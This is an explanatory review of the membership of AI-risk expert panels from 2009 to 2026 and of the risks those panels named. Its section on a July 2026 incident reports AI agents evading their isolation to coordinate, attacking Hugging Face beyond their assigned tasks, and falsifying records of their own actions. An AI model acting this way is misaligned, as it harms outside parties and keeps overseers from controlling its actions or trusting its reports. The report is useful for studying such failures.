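# Who sits on expert panels about AI risk, and which risks the panels name (2009–2026)

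## Which research communities study AI risk, and how panels are filled

An expert panel on artificial intelligence (AI) risk is a group of people whom a professional society, foundation, government or international body asks what could go wrong with AI. Such panels date back to at least 2009. Some consist of a few researchers who talk for a weekend, others include representatives of dozens of countries, and the largest are surveys whose respondents never meet.

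Panels have reached very different conclusions. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that a group of leading AI researchers doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Their 272 specialists placed dangerous AI capabilities among the five most severe risks of the next five years. The two groups had different members and different tasks. The first discussed public fears about AI, while the second scored a list of 24 risks. AI also changed enormously in the years between. It is therefore hard to tell from a panel's conclusions alone how much they depend on who its members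 were.

Public documents usually show a panel's roster, convenor and charge. The roster is the published list of people or organisations that took part. The convenor is the person or institution that called the meeting and either chose the members or set the rules for choosing them. The charge is the question the convenor put to the panel.

### The communities that compete for seats

Mainstream AI researchers, the computer scientists who build and study AI systems, tend to describe risk as a fault in a system or a misuse of it, such as unexpected behaviour, loss of privacy or cleverer malware. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts their standards of evidence with those of safety researchers. Mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, so in most of its branches a 99.9 per cent success rate would count as excellent. Safety researchers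 are concerned with the other 0.1 per cent, because a single failure there could be catastrophic and irreversible.

The AI safety community consists of researchers and funders mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI. Their concerns include loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or correct, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its technical programme took shape in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from exploiting loopholes in their reward, supervising work that people cannot easily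 check, exploring safely, and handling conditions unlike those in training.

It is unclear who belongs to this community. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety research. They argue that this definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. It would count much of the AI ethics community's work as AI safety, though few people in either community describe it that way.

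The AI ethics community studies the harms of deployed systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair treatment at work. It draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. When a system treats people badly, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask which historical inequality the system reflects and whose interests its objective represents.

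Each community criticises the other. Ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that already fall on marginalised groups. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique about anti-Blackness and AI safety, ties the safety movement to eugenics and objects that leading AI companies designed their risk frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. These descriptions come from an opponent of the safety movement, and many safety researchers would dispute them.

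Other fields supply members too, and they do not line up neatly with either community:

- Philosophers appear on both sides. Some work on existential risk and others on fairness, moral status or the question of whose values a system should follow.
- Lawyers and policy scholars tend to see risk as a gap in liability, rights or enforcement.
- Economists look at jobs, inequality, market power and the pressure on competing firms to cut corners.
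- Other social scientists and historians study what AI does to institutions and to the people subject to its decisions, often with earlier technologies in mind.
- Security specialists think in terms of adversaries who might use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, or who might attack the AI systems themselves.

### How far apart safety and ethics research are

Two studies have measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords, so 1 meant "pure" safety, 0 meant "pure" ethics and anything between meant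 "mixed". There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller analysed the network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links joined authors of the same category. Chains of at most five links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the authors' labels at random.

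The 83.1 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret. About half of those 4,564 authors (51.0 per cent) were "mixed", so the network does not consist of two camps that never work on each other's subjects. The method also creates part of the effect, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. For example, two people who wrote their only two papers together will always share a category. Shuffling the labels shows that the pattern is not due to chance, but it does not remove this overlap. The evidence is weaker that a handful of brokers connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was already 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels.

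*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Almost only the ethics papers covered concerns such as algorithmic management at work, data collected without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision. Catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI agents, and tampering with the signals that train a system appeared almost only in the safety papers. Both sets covered opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and, increasingly, malicious use.

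In the same study, a language model scored every ethics and safety paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call low scores on both measures "disengagement", and 95.4 per cent of papers fell into this group. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores don't show whether it was deliberate. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise scores low because it doesn't discuss ethics, as most technical work doesn't. The figure is better evidence that the fields rarely discuss each other than that they are hostile. Open attacks on the other field appeared in only 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers.

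Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension between AI safety and AI ethics comes more from the different disciplines the two fields draw on than from disagreement about values. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this with a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17, grouped by technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative background. Technical researchers placed less value on research with human subjects and collaborated less across disciplines. Most participants were recruited through a conference founded to bring safety and ethics together, so the gap may well be larger in the wider field.

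In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace its foundations to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement devoted to working out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present choices). They examine its web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Funding also mattered, including the large sums that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The community continued after the fund collapsed.

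They observe that members of this community work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. A panel could therefore seat one person from each and look balanced, even though all three had learned to think about AI in the same forums. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that safety researchers are all committed longtermists. They also note that nobody has studied the ethics community in comparable depth. Its recruitment and funding are much less well documented.

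### How seats are filled

The simplest way to fill a panel is by personal invitation. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, convened the 2009 panel, and AAAI published the names of its two co-chairs and its members. Invitation is quick and brings in people the convenor trusts, but it depends on whom the convenor knows. If co-authorship is any guide, a safety or ethics researcher who asks close colleagues for names will hear mostly from their own community.

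When governments nominate a panel's members, the convenor may have little say in who is chosen. Government nomination gives the panel political standing and members from a range of countries. But a ministry may nominate an official or a senior scientist from another field, and a panel that must first balance regions has fewer seats left for balancing disciplines.

An open call lets anyone apply or any organisation propose a candidate. This widens the pool, but candidates must hear of the call and have time to serve for little or no pay. Someone still selects the members, and the selection criteria matter more than the openness of the call, but convenors do not always publish them.

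The last method is to draw up a list for one topic, which is common in surveys and single-subject meetings. Bo and colleagues, for example, describe their list in detail. They wrote to conference attendees who had at least one published paper or a senior post, advertised on social media, and searched for people who had written influential papers. They ended with 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative researchers, over 90 per cent of them in North America or Europe. An average over the whole group would give technical researchers about three times the weight of normative ones, only because of who was on the list and who replied.

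Many panels mix these methods. A convenor may invite the chair, take national nominees as advisers and let the chair recruit the writers. In that case, the writers' backgrounds probably affect the text more than the nominees' do.

### Counting the members

A fair count needs two labels for each panel member, field and employer type. Field is the discipline in which the person trained or mainly works, such as computer science, philosophy or law. Employer type is the kind of organisation the person works for, which can be a university, a company, a government, an AI safety organisation or another civil society body (rights groups, consumer organisations and trade unions). For example, the co-chairs of the 2009 panel, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, had the same field but different types of employer.

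The field and employer labels below all come from published biographies, which leave some people hard to place. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for instance, lists a philosophy department, a software department and Google DeepMind, and could go under two fields and two employer types. When a member has two plausible labels, this section uses the main appointment at the time of the panel and notes any doubt that could change the result.

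Neither label shows whether someone belongs to the safety or the ethics community. A computer scientist can belong to either, both or neither, and short biographies seldom mention which risks concern a person. The count therefore includes community only where a person's employer or published work makes it clear. A headcount also gives equal weight to a chair who drafts the report and a member who attends once, although their contributions are unequal.

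### Three explanations, and a lesson from climate science

If a panel of security specialists warns mainly about cyberattacks, the obvious explanation is that members bring their field's concerns with them. If that is right, disagreements within a panel should follow members' fields, and panels given similar tasks in the same year should name different risks when their members come from different fields.

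A second possibility is that the convenor already held a view of the risk and picked members who shared it. The panel's membership would then match its conclusions without having caused them. Signs of this would be that the convenor had published the view beforehand, that the panel's charge assumed it, and that few members were known to disagree with it.

The third explanation is that both a panel's membership and its conclusions depend on the state of AI. When systems are weak, few people study catastrophic failure, so few such researchers join panels, and the panels have little reason for alarm. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists in 2009 openly described progress as somewhat disappointing. As systems get stronger, more people specialize in severe risk and have more evidence to cite. The best test is whether the same people changed their minds as the technology advanced, and whether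 panels with different members reached similar answers in the same year.

Researchers have asked the same question about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, with far more data. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, by Corbera and colleagues, found that American and British institutions had trained a dominant share of the authors who assessed ways of cutting emissions for the fifth report. *Past peak prominence*, by Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), examined all 33,585 references in the six reports on that subject. Integrated assessment modelling, which uses computer models to treat climate policy largely as an economic problem, supplied 10.2 per cent of the references on average, between three and eight times its share of the literature on cutting emissions. In the third to sixth reports,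 the chapters that relied on it most heavily made up 14.4 per cent of the full text but received 28.8 per cent of the citations in the summaries for policymakers, which governments approve.

Panel membership looks like a good explanation for the modellers' dominance, since most of the dominant modellers were also authors of the reports. Gusheva and colleagues give several other explanations. No other field had synthesised its results in such a usable form, and governments may have found the modellers' global findings easy to accept because they committed no particular country to anything. Seats alone don't easily explain the climate panel's sixth report, in which a larger share of the modellers were authors than in the fifth, but their research made up a smaller share of the references. By then, the modelling field had begun to shrink relative to the rest of the literature.

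## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, convened a panel on how AI might affect society in the long term, and chaired it with Bart Selman. The 25 members, including the two chairs, talked by phone and email for several months, then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Some of them presented the findings at an AI conference that July, and Horvitz and Selman published an interim report in August. AAAI's page on the panel lists no final report, so the public record consists mainly of the chairs' summary, conference slides and what members told journalists.

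### The charge and the 1975 precedent

AAAI asked the panel to consider how and when AI might succeed, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and what socioeconomic, legal and ethical problems might follow. It also asked members to review and respond to concerns about loss of control, which it traced to two authors. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems in a rapidly accelerating cycle. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had written of a coming "singularity", a point at which such machines would transform the world. The panel's report would address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

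Horvitz explained the panel's timing in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Technologists were becoming more vocal about intelligent machines, and Horvitz felt that AI researchers would sooner or later have to make a statement. Horvitz also compared some of the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. Horvitz made these remarks after the Asilomar meeting, so they are weak evidence of what Horvitz thought when choosing the members.

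Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar for its appeal as a meeting place and for its history. In 1975 more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers had met there to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already halted some experiments because they feared biohazards, and the meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue. Horvitz and Selman wanted to show the same sense of responsibility and to write a report as crisp and readable as the biologists'.

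Horvitz and Selman said the similarity ended there, because the biologists had faced a sudden new power during a moratorium, whereas AI had advanced gradually. They still saw reasons to consider AI's effects on society now, such as the faster spread of real applications and the toolkits that let developers outside research use AI methods. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs cited a forthcoming film, "The Singularity is Near", as an example.

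Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, drew a different lesson from it. He told the New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opinions harden, as they had over genetically modified food. The AAAI panel also recommended talking to the public, but mainly to reassure it.

### Who the 25 members were

AAAI published the panelists' names without their fields or employers. Judging by their main appointments, 24 of the 25 worked in AI or a related area of computer science. They included specialists in machine learning (Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng), robotics (Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso) and systems of many interacting agents (Sarit Kraus, Milind Tambe).

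The exception was Margaret Boden, a professor of cognitive science at the University of Sussex who had trained in medicine, philosophy and psychology, though she had written books about AI since the 1970s.

Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is harder to classify because she studied how to model legal reasoning, especially arguments from past cases. This section counts her under computer science. Greg Cooper is also hard to classify because he worked in biomedical informatics. Even if all three count as outsiders, computer scientists held 22 of the 25 seats.

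Horvitz and Selman call the members "thoughtful computer scientists" and "leading AI researchers". Other accounts suggest a more mixed panel. *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), an article in New Scientist, describes a group of AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars. The 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study, which grew out of the panel, credits scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law alongside the AI experts. The members AAAI listed fit the chairs' description better. Unless the panel also consulted people who were not listed, Boden alone represented both cognitive science and philosophy, and Rissland represented law.

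Six panel members, including Barbara Grosz of Harvard University, are missing from AAAI's list of the people photographed at Asilomar, which does include Boden and Rissland.

IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the programme entry for the July briefing, lists the employers of the two chairs and the six members who spoke. Seven of the eight worked at universities, and the other, Horvitz, worked at a company. The full panel had no economist or practising lawyer, and nobody from a civil society body or the few organisations then working on AI safety.

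The panel also lacked specialists in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make moral decisions. Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed this out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, within days of the first press coverage. They had just published a book on the subject and so had a stake in the matter, but the omission is striking because the panel reviewed attempts to govern the behaviour of autonomous systems, which is what machine ethicists study.

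### What the three subgroups concluded

David McAllester chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research that Horvitz and Selman liken to formal versions of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and a large-scale loss of control.

Horvitz and Selman recommend sharing the reasons with the public but do not spell them out. According to Campbell, one reason was that most members saw no projects under way that could lead to systems capable of improving themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a panellist from Oregon State University, added that much AI research aimed to build systems that did one narrow task well.

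The subgroup still wanted more research. Panellists agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying what complex computer systems might do would help reduce unexpected behaviour. Some also wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" and its possible forms, so that researchers could judge how likely each one was. This seems inconsistent with the advice to the public, because it is hard to see how the panel could be confident that an intelligence explosion was unlikely if the idea was still too vague to assess.

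Horvitz and Selman attribute the worry almost entirely to people outside the field: lay people, futurists, science-fiction authors and film-makers. They name the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the leading optimist about a singularity but name no pessimist. The interim report omits Good and Vinge, whom AAAI had cited in the charge. It also omits Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, whom the New York Times listed among the scientists who found the idea plausible and unnerving. A reader of the interim report alone could easily conclude that no scientist shared the concern. The panel suggested telling people how unlikely the radical outcomes were, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to benefits and nearer-term problems.

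The chairs' interim report also omits two points that panellists made in public. According to Campbell, members said at the July briefing that they unanimously agreed human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. The lowest estimate would put it in 2029, well within the working lives of younger researchers.

Tambe's subgroup was supposed to examine the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but the interim report instead discusses shorter-term challenges and gives no dates. Horvitz and Selman present privacy mostly as an opportunity, because AI methods could protect personal data while still letting companies tailor their services. They also call for smoother handovers between automated systems and people, and for machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties.

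The subgroup's most specific warning was that people, organisations and hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims over a long period and then acted in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but urged research on defences before one appeared. Campbell describes an example the panel discussed, in which identity thieves plant a virus on a smartphone. The virus reads the owner's messages, diary and bank details, listens to calls, and then impersonates the owner with little further help from the thieves. Mitchell reasoned that if researchers could write such a program, criminals could too. One outsider, Peter Szolovits of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that ordinary devices had become complex enough for attackers to exploit.

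David Waltz led the subgroup on ethics and law, which asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something harmful that nobody had foreseen, and whether existing law could cope with systems that choose medical treatments or help to aim weapons. The subgroup also discussed machines that simulate emotion and might appear to care about people without feeling anything. Horvitz had already built a system that asked patients about their symptoms and, when a mother said that her child had diarrhoea, replied "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz that this was a great idea because doctors had no time for it.

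Horvitz and Selman recommended engaging ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars on these questions, in effect admitting that the panel lacked them. Grosz's 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list the need for expertise from several disciplines among the panel's findings.

The New York Times reported that the scientists saw a legitimate concern about AI destroying a widening range of jobs, and agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. The interim report does not mention unemployment, and mentions weapons only as an example of a high-stakes decision. The panel had been asked about socioeconomic effects, so its charge does not explain why the report leaves out jobs. The lack of an economist on the panel may have contributed, but members did raise the subject, so the chairs' drafting choices also mattered. The report also omits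 discrimination by automated systems, which few researchers were studying in 2009.

### Insiders, or a field short of breakthroughs?

The AAAI, a professional society, asked its own leading members whether their field was dangerous, and most of them were reassuring. They had an obvious interest in the answer. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo that launched the One Hundred Year Study, asks whether anxiety about losing control of machines could slow or even stop valuable AI research. It recommends addressing such anxieties "even if they are unwarranted", but also allows that study might confirm the danger and point to ways of reducing it.

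An interest in a reassuring answer may not have shaped the verdict, and some members did not leave reassured. Mitchell told the New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic, thinking that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He came away wanting to speak out more, above all about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting. Grosz's slides also mention disagreements among AI researchers about disruption and loss of control. The interim report gives little sense of how wide those disagreements were on the panel.

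Three replies from outside the panel help to distinguish between the explanations. Two of them appeared with the report when Horvitz and Selman reprinted it in a 2012 book about the singularity. In one, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel read the report as reflecting the field's disappointment and frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. Arel thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, and pointed to "deep machine learning", which uses layered networks loosely modelled on the brain and later drove much of AI's progress. Arel argued that researchers should assume human-level AI was possible, rather than dismiss it, and ask how much time people would have to keep control of it.

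Vinge wrote the other reply in the book, and it was much friendlier. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important. He also thought no one needed to raise the alarm about the singularity, since more people would join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

In a third reply, *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected to the message of reassurance. He accepted that people might well keep control of machines, but saw a danger that the machines would serve only some people. He listed mass unemployment, invasion of privacy, robot armies that prop up dictators, and unstable financial markets. In the longer run, he argued, the rich might buy greater intelligence, use it to become richer still, and close off social mobility for everyone else. He counted both the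 panel and Kurzweil among the calming voices, although the panel had treated Kurzweil as a radical.

All three had backgrounds in computing, so a count by field would group them with most of the panel, though Arel and Hibbard drew much more worrying conclusions from the same state of AI. It may have mattered less that nearly all the panel came from one field than that it lacked people who took severe risk seriously. Such people were available. h+ Magazine (2010) published highlights of a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. All had thought about the subject before, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research.

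Horvitz convened the panel, chose a group with few such people, co-chaired it and co-wrote its report. These roles gave him unusual influence over the outcome. But he also included loss of control in the panel's charge, which a convenor who wanted to avoid the subject could have left out.

The state of AI at the time best explains the panel's basic scepticism. The reason Campbell reported, a lack of projects that could produce self-improving systems, was a reasonable observation about research in 2009. The strongest evidence is that, as Selman later reported in *Intelligence Explosion*, a good fraction of AI researchers changed their views after machines began to see and hear. The panel's membership better explains why it treated other people's fears mainly as a problem of public communication. A few members who shared those fears could have pressed the panel to explain its reassurance or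 to set a date for reviewing it.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate them from one another, but many found a way to communicate through a shared system for installing software. Often these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

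About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Some also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

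The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. The figures are therefore approximate, but there is little doubt about the main events. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

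The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can act together against their developers' intentions for several days. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had associated loss of control mainly with popular novels and films. Whether the incident fully counts as loss of control depends on how easily people could have stopped it. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators did not know why so many had ended at once, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. The incident was not an intelligence explosion, because the agents were trying to beat a test rather than design better AI.

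One event 17 years later cannot show that the panel misjudged the odds, because its members were describing the systems and projects they knew, and none of those could have done anything similar. The panel's advice to reassure the public has held up less well, because it came with no date or condition. Its call for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems and its warning about AI-driven cyberattacks have both held up well. However, the panel expected criminals or hostile governments to direct such attacks and assigned malicious use and loss of control to different subgroups, whereas in July 2026 the agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered.

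## The Future of Life Institute conferences in Puerto Rico and Asilomar, 2015 and 2017

In January 2015 five members of the AAAI panel (Boden, Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes and Selman) attended another meeting about the future of AI, in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce existential risk, organized the meeting, and this time the invitations came from people who took severe risk seriously. Its five founders included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who later sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

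### Private meetings and their sponsors

Tallinn paid for the 2015 conference, according to CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Tallinn co-founded, helped organise it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an eleven-member scientific committee. Horvitz and Selman served on it, as did the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier.

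The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. They called this the Chatham House rule, although the usual version lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not name the speaker.

A larger conference followed in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. In *Beneficial AI 2017*, Conn (2017) thanks five sponsors: Tallinn, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project, and a brain research centre whose director, Tomaso Poggio, attended both meetings. Most speakers agreed to let the institute publish their talks, but there is very little public record of the discussion. An attendee wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that conference policy discouraged detailed accounts of who had said what.

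The 2015 conference was meant to identify research that could maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Its four main sessions, each three hours long, covered AI's economic impact, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The second and third topics, which took up half of this time, concerned systems that did not yet exist. The law session was to consider how legislation could best protect "the AI industry and consumers". That wording leaves out people who neither make nor buy AI systems but are subject to their decisions, such as defendants and job applicants.

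### Who came to Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) has biographies of 77 attendees. The table lists each under one field, based on their main work or, where that was unclear, their training. The count excludes seven more people who appear in the group photograph but have no biography.

| Field | Attendees |
|---|---|
| Computer science and AI | 29 |
| Philosophy and ethics | 8 |
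| Physics and other natural sciences | 8 |
| Economics and business research | 6 |
| Neuroscience, psychology and cognitive science | 6 |
| Law and public policy | 5 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 5 |
| Founders, managers and others with no clear research field | 10 |
| **Total** | **77** |

Computer scientists and AI researchers made up 38 per cent of the list, compared with at least 88 per cent of the AAAI panel. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, several of the five mathematicians and statisticians worked on AI, but counting all five as AI researchers would raise the share to only 44 per cent.

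Of the 77, 35 worked or studied at universities, 26 worked at companies or investment firms, 13 at organisations concerned with existential risk or AI safety, and three at other non-profits. None worked for a government. Google, including DeepMind, employed 11 of them, more than any other employer.

The 13 people from existential risk and AI safety organisations were the clearest change since 2009. Six worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre, including its director Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord. Five came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, including Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another eight attendees had their main job elsewhere but had founded, belonged to or held a research post at such an organisation, including Tegmark, Tallinn and Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who co-founded CSER. Together, these 21 people made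 up 27 per cent of the list.

Economists and lawyers were new as well. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT had recently published a book about automation, work and prosperity. David Vladeck had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and Ryan Calo studied the law of robotics. The founders and investors included Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal. The organisers also invited Vinge, Hibbard and Wallach, who had commented on the AAAI panel without serving on it.

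No biography describes a sociologist or a historian, and nobody worked for a trade union or a civil rights group. A few people had been closer to such work earlier in their careers, including Vladeck, who had spent more than 25 years at a public interest law firm, and a Google manager who had started out at Amnesty International. Several economists studied what automation does to jobs, but no attendee represented workers. No biography mentions research on discrimination by automated systems. Philosophy was much better represented, with eight people, though half of them worked on existential risk or at an institute devoted to it.

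### Selman's account of why researchers changed their minds

Selman spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk. His slides begin with the AAAI panel, which by his account saw no need for urgent action and thought outsiders' warnings were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

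The first of several reasons Selman gave was that machine perception was starting to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had built methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing could do so reliably. Selman's example was Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, which Selman said "drove around 'blind'". Once machines could see and hear, many methods developed over the previous decades became useful because researchers could connect them to perception.

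The slides also credit deep learning, which had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than its inventors had in the 1980s. Selman noted that nobody had predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale new to the field. Selman still saw large gaps, above all in common sense. For example, a machine reading a sentence about a ball crashing through a table might not be able to tell which of the two was made of Styrofoam.

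Selman's account is the best direct evidence that progress in AI, rather than a change in membership, shifted opinion. He had co-chaired the earlier panel and worked in the same field throughout, and he was describing colleagues whose views had changed before the Puerto Rico conference. He also gave a specific reason, which matches what was happening in AI at the time.

Selman's account is still one person's impression, given to an audience that included many people who wanted to hear it, and "a good fraction" is vague. He reported a change in how near human-level AI seemed, not in how dangerous it seemed, and he said there was no consensus about what to do. Other influences included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Some researchers may also have worried earlier without saying so. According to Slate Star Codex, a speaker at the 2017 meeting described a postdoctoral researcher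 who hid an interest in AI safety from a professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. If there were many such people, part of the change was in what researchers felt able to say.

Selman compared AI with the recombinant DNA research that biologists had discussed at Asilomar in 1975. Those experiments posed immediate risks, which physical containment did much to reduce. AI researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder because they also had ordinary uses. Selman preferred safeguards built into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate modules that monitor them as they run.

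### The open letter and the research priorities of 2015

The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter calls for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but names no particular danger. More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000.

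The letter's signatories included Boden, Dietterich, Horvitz, Mitchell, Parkes and Selman from the AAAI panel, and Itamar Arel, who had criticised the panel's report. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in deep learning, also signed, although none of them is on the Puerto Rico list. People could sign without believing that loss of control was a risk, so the broad support is little evidence of concern about it. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed in 2015 and two years later called worries about superintelligence a distraction.

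The research agenda attached to the letter is much more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into short-term and long-term questions. The short-term part covers unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and cyberattacks. It also sorts technical failures into four kinds:

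- Verification asks whether the engineers built the system correctly, meaning that it meets its formal specification.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could meet its specification by dumping the same dirt and collecting it again.
- Security asks whether unauthorised people can manipulate the system.
- Control asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

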